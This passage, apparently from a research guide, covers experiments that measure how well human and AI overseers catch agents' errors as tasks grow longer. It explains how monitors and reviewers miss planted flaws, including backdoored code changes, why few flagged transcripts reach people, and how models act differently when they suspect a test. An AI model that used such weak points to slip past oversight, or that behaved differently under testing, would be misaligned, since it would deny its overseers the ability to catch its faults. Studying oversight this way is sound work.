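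For AI overseers, an underestimate seems more likely, since similar models may miss the same errors. Even Litvak's varied systems all missed the same seven omissions, which no calculation from their overlap could have revealed. The two-reviewer method is still useful for checking supposedly sound work before planting errors in it. A high estimate is a good reason to keep looking, though work with a low estimate may still contain errors.

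### Are natural errors harder to catch?

In *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, Venkat and Anjali (2026) tested planted and natural errors on the same system, which answers questions by querying a database. The system uses a confidence score to decide whether to show each answer, show it with a warning or withhold it. They planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, 60 of each. When an error changed the query, they ran the new query and had the model rewrite its answer to match the wrong result.

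Fixed rules covered four of the eight kinds of planted error, such as a query that names a nonexistent table, and the system withheld every answer with one of these errors. Catching the other four kinds depended on an AI judge, and the system withheld 70% to 90% of those answers. It withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model had produced by itself.

The gap is even larger after accounting for false alarms:

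| Error | Faulty answers withheld | Correct answers withheld | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted: wrong time window | 90% | 42% | 48 points |
| Planted: wrong calculation, such as a sum for an average | 75% | 38% | 37 points |
| Planted: answer to a different question | 75% | 33% | 42 points |
| Planted: incomplete answer | 70% | 33% | 37 points |
| Natural errors | 44% | 36% | 8 points |

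The correct answers are the unaltered originals for planted errors and all the correct answers in the set for natural errors. On natural errors, using the score to choose which answers to withhold was barely better than choosing at random.

Part of the gap may come from the labels. An AI model labeled the natural answers as right or wrong, and a rebuilt version later changed 114 verdicts from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong. The choice of planted errors probably matters more, because they were the kinds the designers had built the checks to catch, while natural errors could be of other kinds. The catch rate for natural errors could therefore realistically be half the rate for planted ones, as in the pessimistic version of Mills's estimate.

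The gap doesn't always go in the same direction. Fox and colleagues tested one method on both their constructed notes and notes from commercial products. Its catch rate for omissions rose from 25% on the constructed notes to 52% on the commercial ones, and its false-alarm rate rose from 3% to 22%. The commercial notes left out more facts, so the method had more to flag in all of them.

Experimenters can also reuse natural errors that someone has already found. *VADE* (2026) took 133 defects from real finance and law analyses and gave the unrepaired versions to a new inspector, who found 57% of the defects and missed 32% entirely. Most of the 42 missed defects were serious, since 29 had led to a change in the core conclusion. This method has its own bias, because it can't include errors that nobody has found.

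A length study should include some natural errors in every band and compare their catch rate with that of the planted errors. If the planted rate falls from 90% on short tasks to 70% on long ones while the natural rate falls from 60% to 30%, a study with only planted errors would understate the decline.

### Planting errors in live review

Planted errors can also show whether oversight works in daily use. Gull and colleagues did this on a small scale when they had experts certify their engineering problems. Each expert reviewed 30 problem templates mixed with four defective ones, without knowing which were planted. All 15 experts, three in each of five fields, rejected all four, making 60 correct rejections out of 60. This is good evidence that the experts were paying attention, but weaker evidence that they would catch subtler errors.

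*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies plant flaws in the work of their internal agents, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and report the share that both AI monitors and human reviewers miss. Other industries already run such tests. The US Transportation Security Administration projects fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' X-ray feeds, and clinical laboratories have to process samples whose correct results they don't know.

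A live test includes failures that a laboratory study leaves out, such as work that never reaches a reviewer. Pistillo and colleagues cite figures from Anthropic, whose monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week. People review about 50 of them. If those were chosen at random, a flagged transcript would have a 1 in 2,000 chance of reaching a person. Automatic filters and AI summaries should make serious flaws more likely to reach a person, but Anthropic hasn't extensively tested those steps.

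The company should therefore record the stage at which each planted flaw is missed or dropped. If monitors flag 80% of the flaws, 10% of those flags reach a person, and the person recognizes 90% of the flaws she sees, human reviewers catch about 7% of the planted flaws. A study that gave the same reviewers every faulty item would measure a 90% catch rate.

Planting flaws in live work is also risky, because a missed flaw could end up in a working product. The experimenter needs a private record of every planted flaw and an automatic step that removes each one before anyone uses the work. She also needs people to check a sample of the flags that don't match a planted flaw, since live work has no controls known to be free of flaws.

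Pistillo and colleagues warn that tests with planted errors probably overstate real detection, because both people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. Planting errors rarely and at irregular intervals would reduce that suspicion, but a company might then need months to collect enough cases on its longest tasks.

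## Separating task length from difficulty and transcript size

Suppose an overseer's balanced accuracy is 90% on two-hour database migrations and 70% on forty-hour ones. The longer migrations probably involved more and harder decisions. The agents also left longer transcripts and may have made different kinds of mistakes. Any of these changes could explain the fall, and each calls for a different remedy. If the size of the transcript is the problem, a good summary might restore the overseer's accuracy. If she can't judge the individual decisions, a summary won't help, and she needs more expertise.

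*Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem for agents. An agent may fail more often on long tasks because more stages have to go right, because each stage is harder, or because earlier work makes later stages harder. Measuring task length by how long people take doesn't separate these causes, because two tasks that take people equally long can differ in how many stages they have, how much the stages depend on each other, and how easy they are to check.

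Transcript size also doesn't always increase with task length. Retries can make the transcript of an easy task long, and *The Horizon Gap* notes that the software around a model can fit a long task into a short context by summarizing or discarding earlier steps.

### Where length predicts difficulty

Difficulty follows length more closely in some subjects than in others. METR's 2025 paper *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated how much an agent's odds of failure rise when a task's length doubles. On METR's own software and research tasks, the odds rise by a factor of about 1.8. METR treats a factor below 1.28 as too weak for a time horizon to be meaningful.

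The relationship between task length and success was strong in competitive programming and weak in questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67.4% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Irrelevant footage doesn't seem to explain why the drop was so small. METR ran GPT-4o-mini on 3,000 questions from a benchmark that records how much footage each question requires. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered its success rate by about 0.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 2.1 to a rise of 0.3. METR suspects that a question about a long video takes no more steps to answer than one about a short video.

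A video's length is also a poor measure of task length, since viewers can skip ahead. A strong relationship between length and failure doesn't establish that length causes failure. METR suspects that hard programming problems are harder than easy ones for reasons besides length. All these results concern agents doing tasks, and the relationship may be different for overseers. Applying the same calculation to overseers' mistakes in a small pilot in the chosen subject would be an easy first check.

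### Studies that sort transcripts by length

The simplest way to study length is to collect agents' natural errors, sort the transcripts from short to long, and compare how well judges do. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,000 transcripts from four benchmarks of question answering and tool use. Two experts labelled each of the 8,509 steps as helpful, neutral or harmful. They could consult the official solutions and three AI models' labels, and they agreed on 89.1% of steps. When a separate group relabelled 100 transcripts without seeing the models' labels, its labels matched the originals on 84% of steps.

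Fan and colleagues then tested AI models as judges. On the longest quarter of transcripts in each benchmark, the share of steps that judges labelled correctly fell by 3.8 to 13.5 percentage points, depending on the judge. The share of transcripts in which they correctly identified the first error fell by 10.8 to 21.7 points. Accuracy generally fell less for stronger models.

Fan and colleagues sorted within each benchmark, so the fall doesn't come from comparing easy benchmarks with hard ones. But agents still failed more often in the long transcripts. In GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, 59 of the 250 transcripts have eight or more steps, roughly the longest quarter. Agents failed in about 52 of those 59 (88%), compared with 67% of all the GAIA transcripts.

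This matters because the judges that Fan and colleagues examined in detail were too ready to label steps as helpful. In the extreme case, a judge that never reports an error would get full credit on first-error accuracy for every error-free transcript and none for the rest. If every successful run were free of errors and every failed run contained one, this judge would score 33% on all of GAIA and 12% on the long transcripts, a fall of 21 points with no change in skill. The example exaggerates the effect, because real judges are better than this and successful runs do contain some errors, but some of the reported fall could come from the higher failure rate on long transcripts.

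The decline looks even steeper in *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether AI systems can find the critical step in a failed run, the earliest mistake that caused the failure. Existing methods found the exact step in 35% to 50% of the shortest transcripts and in fewer than 15% of the longest. The researchers' own system, TrajDebug, found it in just over 20% of the longest.

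Qi and colleagues took some of their transcripts from earlier benchmarks and had people label 486 new ones. Three annotators read each new transcript along with details of the failure and suggestions from three AI models, and at least two annotators had to support the label. For software engineering, the researchers kept only the 86 of 110 transcripts on which two annotators agreed, so the most ambiguous long runs are missing.

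Their length comparison mixes very different kinds of work. The table averages their per-dataset accuracy results for the seven models that they simply prompted to find the critical step.

| Dataset | Kind of work | Average steps | Critical step found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, algorithm-generated | Questions for teams of agents | 9 | 40% |
| GAIA | Research questions | 29 | 30% |
| τ²-Bench | Customer service | 29 | 46% |
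| Who&When, hand-crafted | Questions for teams of agents | 52 | 18% |
| WebShop | Simulated shopping | 52 | 22% |
| ALFWorld | Simulated household tasks | 60 | 13% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 120 | 14% |

GAIA and τ²-Bench transcripts are equally long on average, but the models scored 16 points higher on τ²-Bench. They also did about as well on software engineering as on household tasks half as long. Datasets with longer transcripts tend to have lower scores, but with only seven datasets it is hard to tell how much of the trend is due to length.

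A correct answer also becomes less likely by chance as transcripts grow. A randomly chosen step is right about 11% of the time in a nine-step transcript and 0.8% of the time in a 120-step one. Relative to chance, the models did better on the software transcripts, at about 17 times chance, than on the shortest ones, at less than four times chance. Asking for a verdict of sound or faulty avoids this problem, because a random guess is right half the time at any length. Qi and colleagues also used only failed runs, so their results don't include a false-alarm rate.

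Some of the decline may come from text that was cut from the models' input. The researchers cut each step to 2,048 characters and each transcript to 16,384 tokens, which leaves about 137 tokens per step for a 120-step run. Allowing more characters per step didn't improve accuracy. But when they replaced TrajDebug's summaries of earlier steps with the same kind of truncation, its accuracy on software engineering fell from 24% to 15%. A study should therefore report how much of each transcript the overseer could read.

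Longer runs also contain more mistakes that don't affect the outcome. Annotators found 381 errors in a sample of 50 failed runs, an average of 7.6 per run, and longer runs had more of them. Only one error per run was critical, and the agents later fixed 62% of the others. An overseer of a long run therefore has more chances to object to a mistake that the agent has already fixed.

The mix of transcripts also matters. In *DeFA* (2026), a system for finding the critical step was right on 45.8% of Who&When transcripts with 11 to 32 steps and 17.2% of those with 33 to 130. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) reports that the benchmark's algorithm-generated transcripts average fewer than nine steps and its hand-crafted ones average 50. The longest group is therefore probably almost all hand-crafted. *Who Broke the System?* also sorted the algorithm-generated transcripts by length and found no clear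 trend among them.

### A test that changed only the transcript

To isolate the effect of transcript size, an experimenter must lengthen the transcript while keeping the evidence the same. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, did this with AI monitors that check whether an assistant has leaked one customer's data to another. In each session, the assistant states a piece of personal data, such as a delivery address. The monitor also sees a second run of the same request, with only the other customer's data changed. If the answer differs between the runs, it must depend on the other customer's data, and the monitor should block it.

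Xu varied session length from 2 to 64 turns. The answer always came at the midpoint, and the surrounding turns were unrelated to whether a leak had occurred. An automatic check caught two pieces of filler that contained possible answers. In a control condition where monitors saw only one run and couldn't tell whether there was a leak, their average accuracy stayed between 49.6% and 50.3% at every length, so the filler didn't indicate whether one had occurred.

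With both runs and the rule for comparing them, five of the seven monitors did as well on long sessions as on short ones, or up to 9 points better. The other two, Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B, lost up to 39 points, falling from near-perfect accuracy to barely better than chance. The average declined smoothly even though no individual monitor did. If five monitors score 95% and two score 55%, for example, the average is 84%, which is at least 11 points away from every monitor's score. The two monitors' scores on short sessions didn't predict their drop, so experimenters should test and plot each overseer separately.

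Xu's result is good evidence that longer transcripts alone can make some monitors fail. It doesn't show how common this is among current models, since the seven models tested included older ones such as GPT-4o. The monitors also only had to compare two values, while an overseer of a real forty-hour project has to understand how the many pieces of work fit together.

### Padding the transcript

Xu's method is a form of padding, in which the experimenter adds irrelevant work to an attempt without changing the correct verdict. The task length stays the same, so any change in accuracy comes from the size of the transcript. *BabelJudge* (2026) tests for a bias towards length by padding an agent's run with redundant, repeated steps and measuring how often an AI judge prefers the longer version.

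Repeated steps are risky filler in an oversight study, because an overseer could reasonably object to them. Fan and colleagues' annotators, for example, marked an agent down for repeating a failed action without changing its approach. For the database migration, the experimenter might instead add steps in which the agent reads documentation for tables the job doesn't involve. She should add the same filler to the sound and faulty copies.

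Padding is artificial because the overseer can safely ignore all of it. In a real long task, a decision from the first hour may determine whether the code from the thirtieth hour is correct. An overseer who stays accurate on padded transcripts has shown she can find the relevant part, but she might still struggle when most of the transcript is relevant.

### Chaining short tasks

Chaining problems together increases the number of steps while keeping each one about equally hard. *R-Horizon* (2025) links maths problems so that each one needs the answer to the one before, and *h1* (2025) does the same with short problems such as school maths test questions. The experimenter knows the right answer to every problem, so she can see where the agent first went wrong. The problems have to depend on each other because, under METR's rule on divisible work, a set of separate problems doesn't count as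 longer than the individual problems.

An overseer can become less accurate on longer chains even if she judges each link equally well. Suppose she flags a faulty link with probability c and a sound link with probability f, independently, and rejects the whole chain if she flags anything. She wrongly rejects a sound chain of n links with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ,

and rejects a chain with one faulty link with probability

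1 − (1 − c)(1 − f)ⁿ⁻¹.

With c at 80% and f at 2%, the results are:

| Links | Faulty chains rejected | Sound chains rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 2% | 89% |
| 10 | 83% | 18% | 83% |
| 50 | 93% | 64% | 64% |

The overseer catches more faulty chains as they get longer, but only because she raises more false alarms. If she scores 64% on real chains of 50 links, the number of links explains the whole decline. If she scores 55%, something else is also making her worse, such as fatigue or losing track of earlier answers.

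This adapts a comparison that Peng and colleagues propose for agents. If an agent succeeds at each of four repairs 80% of the time, independently, it should complete all four 0.8⁴ = 41% of the time. If it completes all four only 10% of the time, its failure rate on individual repairs doesn't fully explain the result. They call the logarithm of predicted success divided by actual success the "horizon residual". Here it is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.4. It measures the size of the unexplained gap but doesn't identify the cause.

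Chains leave out much of what makes long work hard to judge. If the agent writes down every intermediate answer, ten overseers could each check a few links, even though the agent had to solve them in order. Chains made from separate, clean tasks also lack the errors that come from an agent's own earlier work. In ChainSWE, a study cited by Peng and colleagues, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started from correct code but only 36.5% when they started from code they had already changed.

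### Moving the error

The experimenter can also keep the work and its length fixed while planting the same error near the beginning, middle or end. Differences in the catch rate then come from the error's position. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), models that checked financial documents were best at finding errors in the last third, followed by the first third, and worst in the middle.

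Natural errors aren't spread evenly through a transcript. Fan and colleagues found that in research questions the first error often came at the first step, frequently because the agent called a tool incorrectly. In customer service, first errors tended to come later, often when the agent broke a company policy or misunderstood a new request. If errors in long tasks tend to fall in the middle, where overseers look least carefully, oversight accuracy will drop even if overseers read long and short transcripts the same way.

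Varying the distance between the error and the evidence against it also helps. In one of Qi and colleagues' examples, an airline policy at the start of the transcript requires all flights in a reservation to have the same cabin class. At step 25, the agent breaks this rule by offering to upgrade only the outbound flight. An experimenter could repeat the rule just before the error in half of the copies of the transcript. If overseers catch the error much more often in those copies than in the others, the main problem is distance rather than a failure to understand the rule.

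Moving an error can make it unrealistic. A database design mistake would normally occur near the start, and later steps would build on it. If the experimenter moves it to the end, it has fewer consequences and leaves fewer clues. This experimental design works best for small errors that could plausibly occur anywhere, such as the line that drops customers without a postcode.

### Crossing length with difficulty

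A factorial design combines every level of one factor with every level of another. Peng and colleagues suggest crossing the number of dependent stages with the difficulty of each stage. In an oversight study, the relevant difficulty is how hard each part is to check, as in these versions of the database migration:

| | Parts easy to check | Parts hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Short | One table, with clear rules and a test | One table, with ambiguous rules and no test |
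| Long | Forty dependent tables, with clear rules and a test for each | Forty dependent tables, with ambiguous rules and one test at the end |

Suppose balanced accuracy is 95% on the short, easy version of a task and 90% on the long, easy one, but 80% on the short, hard version and 60% on the long, hard one. Greater length then lowers accuracy by 5 points when the parts are easy to check and by 20 points when they are hard. Researchers who tested only the short, easy version and the long, hard one would find a fall of 35 points and might attribute all of it to length.

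The experimenter should measure the difficulty of the parts rather than rely on her own impression. She can have overseers judge single parts, with ample time, and then choose parts so that overseers' accuracy is similar on those in the short and long versions. The measurement has to use the same kind of overseer as the main study, because a rule that seems ambiguous to one overseer may be obvious to another who knows the business.

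Some of the combinations of length and difficulty that this control requires may be rare in practice. Few real forty-table migrations have clear rules and a good test for every table. The design can estimate the effect of length at each level of difficulty, but the experimenter also needs to know how often each combination occurs to predict accuracy on real work.

### Judging the same work whole or in parts

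In the last design, one group of overseers judges an attempt as a whole and another judges the same attempt piece by piece. The difficulty of the work and the errors in it are the same for both groups, so a difference in accuracy comes from how much the overseer has to judge at once.

*Who Broke the System?* compares these two approaches on hand-crafted transcripts that average about 50 steps. With a small Qwen model, the paper's own method found the exact step that caused the failure in 16.7% of cases when it read the whole transcript at once and in 37.5% when it went step by step. With a small Llama model, accuracy rose only from 20.8% to 25%. These percentages correspond to a test set of 24 transcripts, so the first gain is five transcripts and the second is one. An older method with the same Qwen model found the correct step in one of the 24 transcripts with either approach.

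Reviewing step by step doesn't necessarily mean reading less. In that experiment, the model received the whole conversation up to the current step each time, so later steps still came with a long history. To isolate the effect of the amount of text, an experimenter should limit what the overseer sees alongside each part. She should also give both groups the same total review time, and expect more false alarms from the group that gives more separate verdicts, for the same reason as with long chains.

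Someone also has to decide where to divide the work, and the division can hide errors. If one part of the migration stores customer numbers as text and another expects integers, each part may look correct on its own. The experimenter should report separate catch rates for errors within a part and errors in how the parts fit together.

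## Setting the overseer's time, tools and working conditions

The five-minute limit in Anthropic's 2022 reading experiment made an easy task hard. An overseer's measured accuracy on a forty-hour project will also depend heavily on how much time she gets to review it. Experimenters therefore have to decide how review time should change with task length before they can say whether accuracy falls as tasks get longer.

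### Fixed and proportional budgets

A fixed budget gives the overseer the same time for every item, and a proportional budget gives her a share of the task length.

| Task length | Fixed budget | Proportional budget (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 6 minutes |
| 5 hours | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 40 hours | 30 minutes | 4 hours |

A fixed time budget shows what happens to accuracy if agents take on longer work and reviewers' schedules stay the same. Accuracy will probably fall at some point, so the useful result is where it falls and how fast. A proportional budget tests whether oversight stays accurate when review time grows in proportion to task length. If accuracy holds when a reviewer gets 10% of the time she would need to do each task herself, then working full-time she can check ten times as much work as she could do, however long the individual tasks are.

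Whether the overseer's time budget is proportional to task length or fixed can reverse the trend in accuracy. If the budget is a tenth of the task's length, the overseer gets six minutes for a one-hour task. That may barely be enough to read the instructions, so accuracy could rise as tasks get longer. With a fixed budget of half an hour, the same overseer might do very well on the one-hour task and then get steadily worse as tasks get longer.

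Proportional budgets are also hard to maintain as agents produce more. In *Flow-by-Flow*'s model, if the total review load grows by 30% a year and staffing is otherwise constant, doubling the number of reviewers delays the point at which they fall behind by only 2.6 years. Companies may then drift towards a fixed budget without deciding to.

### What happened when patent examiners had less time

The US Patent Office gives examiners more hours for complex subjects. A junior examiner gets 45.1 hours for an application about artificial intelligence and 19.7 for one about compound tools. Each promotion cuts the allowance by roughly 10% to 15%, so an examiner at a senior grade gets 23.4 hours for an artificial intelligence application.

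*Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2014) used these promotions to study the effect of review time, with data on 1.4 million applications. It compared each examiner before and after promotion. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical unit, so senior examiners don't simply get the easier ones. Promotions also come at different points in people's careers, which helps separate the effect of less time from the effect of more experience.

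When patent examiners had about half as many hours, the share of applications they granted rose by as much as 9 to 19 percentage points. They searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer objections that an invention was obvious, which take especially long because the examiner has to combine several sources. The extra patents were probably weaker, since owners renewed them less often and later patents cited them less.

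Frakes and Wasserman's study is unusually good evidence that time pressure changes real verdicts, but it doesn't give an error rate because they had no ground truth and assumed that examiners with enough time decide correctly on average. Some of the promotions also reduce the checking of an examiner's own decisions, while others change only the hours. The pressure seems to have continued. In 2025, GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported that nearly 50 examiners in focus groups said they prioritize the number of applications they finish over the quality of their reviews.

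The direction of the effect depends on a legal rule. Examiners must grant an application unless they can give a reason to reject it, so running out of time makes approval more likely. In a company that blocks all work until a reviewer signs it off, the same pressure could produce false alarms instead. Researchers should therefore tell overseers which verdict counts if time runs out before they decide.

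### Measuring accuracy at several budgets

It is better to test several budgets in each length band than to choose one. These invented figures show balanced accuracy for a single group of overseers:

| Review time | 1-hour tasks | 8-hour tasks | 40-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 85% | 68% | 58% |
| 1 hour | 92% | 85% | 66% |
| 4 hours | not tested | 91% | 77% |
| 16 hours | not tested | not tested | 85% |

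Holding accuracy at 85% takes 15 minutes of review for a one-hour task, one hour for an eight-hour task and 16 hours for a forty-hour task. Review time grows more slowly than task length between one and eight hours (4 times versus 8 times), but faster between eight and forty hours (16 times versus 5 times). A company that saw these figures might let agents do eight-hour tasks and split up the longer ones. With only the 15-minute row, it would know that accuracy falls on longer tasks but not how much review time would prevent the fall.

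The range of budgets tested can also affect the conclusion. In the lookup experiment from *Counting the Bandages*, the AI reviewer caught only 48% of the errors with three lookups but all of them with nine. Someone who had tested no more than three lookups might have concluded that the reviewer was poor.

An experimenter can save effort by asking the same overseer for a provisional verdict after 15 minutes, one hour and four hours. But people may defend their early answers, and someone who knows she has four hours will spend the first 15 minutes differently from someone who has only 15. A smaller group with a single deadline would show whether these effects matter. In every design, the experimenter should record how long each overseer works, because many will stop early.

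### Tools, help and other conditions

Two overseers who each have 30 minutes can still have to do different work if their tools differ. One who is allowed to run the customer-database program can enter a record without a postcode and see it disappear, while one who is only allowed to read the code has to notice the line that causes this. The experimenter should either hold time, tools and working conditions constant across length bands or vary them deliberately, and should report each one.

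| Condition | What to report |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Whether the overseer sees the transcript, the code and the agent's summary, and how the display arranges them |
| Tools | Whether she may run the program, write tests or search the web |
| AI help | The model, its instructions and limits, and its cost per item |
| Share of faulty work | The share in each length band, and what the experimenter tells her about it |
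| Training | Practice items, relevant experience, and familiarity with the project |
| Feedback | Whether and when she learns that a verdict was right or wrong |
| Order and workload | How the experimenter shuffles the items, and how many the overseer reviews in a day |

The order of reviews needs some planning, because a four-hour review fills half a working day. If every overseer starts with short items and finishes with long ones, tiredness will look like an effect of task length. Experimenters can mostly avoid this by spreading each length band over several days and starting different overseers with different bands.

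The overseer's budget should include the cost of AI help. If a reviewer costs $100 an hour and her assistant costs $20 per item, then 30 minutes with the assistant should be compared with 42 minutes without it, because the two cost the same. AI help can save time as well as improve accuracy. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who check whether a case meets the requirements for a default judgment, a ruling against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit. The assistant raised their accuracy by 5.3 points and cut their review time by 26%. Each check took less than a minute, though, so the result is weak evidence about longer tasks.

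Money spent on review would sometimes do more good if spent on a stronger model. *Counting the Bandages* compared a cheaper model's drafts plus a review with a stronger model's unreviewed drafts. No errors got through in either case, but the version with review cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long. The comparison used only 20 sets of documents, so it could easily have missed a rare error.

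### Finding the evidence in a long transcript

Transcripts often contain the evidence an overseer needs to catch an error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* used an AI model to annotate 95 failed runs, and in 72% of them something in the transcript contradicted the error before the run failed. In most of those runs, no agent acted on it. An overseer can't see this evidence in the final result alone, and still has to find it when given the whole transcript.

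Sun and colleagues built AgentMonBench to test whether AI monitors can do that. It has three sets of 100 examples:

- SpecGAP removes requirements from a program's documentation. The monitor has to find important choices in the code that the documentation no longer settles.
- SilentSwap uses the altered programs mentioned earlier, which pass their existing tests. Each contains five changes for the monitor to find.
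- FeedbackTrace uses real programming sessions, cut off just before the user objected to something. The monitor has to identify the decision that the user needed to check, and cite the evidence for it.

Monitors did worse on longer sessions. In the shortest third of FeedbackTrace sessions, three models cited at least one correct piece of evidence 67% of the time on average, compared with 42% in the longest third, where the median session was about nine times as long. Each third contained different sessions, so length may not be the only cause of the difference.

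Sun and colleagues then organized the evidence before the monitor saw it. For a session, their program groups each request with the agent's actions and response, and keeps links to the original text. This raised the score on the longest third by 11 points. For the two sets of programs, they also varied how many rounds of searching and reading the monitor could use, from four to eight. With organized evidence, this changed the main scores by less than 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, so within that narrow range, organizing the evidence better helped more than allowing more rounds.

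Organizing the evidence doesn't prevent every failure. On the two sets of programs, 69% to 81% of the remaining failures came after the monitor already had the relevant evidence. False alarms were also common. In a separate test, GPT-5.6 Luna flagged 90% of the 50 FeedbackTrace sessions that called for a warning and 88% of the 50 that didn't, for a balanced accuracy of 51%. Organizing the evidence raised its balanced accuracy to 55% and GLM-5.3's from 55% to 69%.

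The researchers also added evidence-based reviews to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The reviews prompt it to look for ambiguities before it follows a plan, and to check its changes and conclusions before it reports. In one task, Codex without the reviews replaced a classifier that got 86 of 120 answers right with one that got 90. With the reviews, it found that some of the extra training data came from the examples used for scoring, so it kept the original classifier and told the user why. It disclosed the key issue in all five research tasks with the reviews and in none without them. But it attempted each task only once per condition. Every task also had a known problem, so these cases don't show how often the reviews would raise needless concerns.

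A well-organized display can also mislead people. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports Microsoft-led studies in which participants found errors at a lower rate with a flowchart of the agent's process than with two other designs. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. With the final design, which listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people who missed an error were more confident than with the old display. Each study had only 12 participants.

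### Checking without finding the fault

*Looks Fine to Me* followed 36 people, mostly intermediate Python programmers, as they worked with a coding agent. Each person did six short tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote one correct program, one with a defect that the supplied checks missed, and one that visibly failed the checks. The order varied between people. Participants could read and run the code, write their own examples and question the agent. The instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions.

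Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant went beyond the compulsory check, but in only 35 did this produce evidence that could reveal the defect. For example, one program ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't expose this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would. In five of the 35 cases, the participant saw the evidence but didn't realise what it meant.

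Participants' confidence didn't reliably indicate whether they had caught a defect, since they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 for 79% of the defects they missed. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. This difference doesn't prove that five more minutes would have helped on the unresolved tasks, because fixing a defect also takes time.

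Working conditions seem to have made a large difference in the experiment mentioned at the start. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, and the tasks varied in difficulty, with success rates from 8% to 75%. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for the task, but they call the evidence only suggestive. Across all task orders, people did about equally well before and after a visible failure.

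Feedback may have had a more lasting effect. After the first round, participants saw which of their programs had failed, and their success rate on silent defects rose from 28% to 51%. Practice could explain some of this improvement. One participant said the results made them suspect a trap in the questions, which wouldn't happen on an ordinary workday. The tasks were single functions with planted defects, so the percentages don't apply to a day's worth of code.

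### Why rare faults are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment in which the miss rate rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before they reported one, but their ability to tell targets from other items didn't reliably change. Professionals showed no clear advantage over novices. Smaller studies tended to find larger effects, so the true average may be lower. Based on an experiment with 60 people, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attributed more of the misses to drifting attention in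 *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. If they are right, shorter sessions might help.

An overseer's balanced accuracy can stay almost the same even when she becomes less willing to flag work. Suppose she catches 84% of faulty work and flags 16% of sound work when half of it is faulty. If faults were rarer and her underlying ability were the same, she might catch 69% of faulty work and flag 7% of sound work. Her balanced accuracy would fall only from 84% to 81%, but the share of faults she misses would almost double, from 16% to 31%.

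AI reviewers can also check less when errors are rare. In *Counting the Bandages*, when the prompt gave an error rate of 2%, reviewers checked nothing in three out of four reviews. In nearly every review they checked either everything or nothing, and they switched between the two near the point where checking stopped being worth its stated cost. A reviewer that skips checks because they aren't worth the cost can therefore appear unable to find errors.

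This is a problem for tests with many planted faults. The even mix of sound and faulty work recommended earlier probably makes human overseers more alert than they would be in practice, which would overstate the catch rate. The overstatement could be largest on short tasks, where agents rarely fail and an even mix is least realistic. The real catch rate might then fall less steeply with task length than the measured one.

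Planted faults also teach people what to look for. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for a letter that appeared in 10% of displays. Adding 50 displays that always contained the letter helped them find it in the ordinary displays without increasing false alarms. When there were two letters to find, the added displays mainly improved detection of the letter they showed more often. An overseer who has just met several planted cases of missing records will probably look for missing records, and may be no better at noticing a wrong currency. Flaws seeded in live review to measure detection could therefore also improve detection of similar flaws.

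The main experiment can still use an even mix, as long as the experimenter also runs a smaller group at a realistic fault rate. If 5% of the work is faulty and each item takes half an hour to review, it takes 300 hours to review enough work to include 30 faults, so a realistic rate is practical mainly for short tasks. She should keep the mix of fault types the same in every band and include types that appear only once. She should withhold feedback until the end, unless real overseers would get it. Caruso and colleagues found that feedback after every item was associated with a larger low-prevalence effect, perhaps because it keeps reminding people how rare the targets are.

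## Sample size and fitting the accuracy curve

An overseer's verdicts on similar work tend to be right or wrong together, so 100 verdicts usually provide less evidence than 100 independent ones would. Suppose an overseer judges five attempts in each of 20 task families, one of which is customer database migrations. If she understands customer databases, she will probably judge all five migrations well, and if she doesn't, she may misjudge all five. Statisticians call this clustering and measure it with the within-family correlation ρ, which is 0 when verdicts in a family are unrelated and 1 when they are always right or wrong together.

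If n is the number of verdicts and m the number in each family, the equivalent number of independent verdicts is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

With a correlation of 0.5, the 100 verdicts carry as much information as 100/3, or about 33, independent ones. If the overseer is right 75% of the time, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 33) ≈ 0.15,

or 15 percentage points. An experimenter who ignored the clustering would report 8.5 points.

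More attempts from the same families barely help, as the table shows for the same accuracy and correlation:

| Families | Attempts in each | Verdicts | Equivalent independent verdicts | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 33 | 15 points |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 36 | 14 points |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 39 | 14 points |
| 40 | 2 | 80 | 53 | 12 points |
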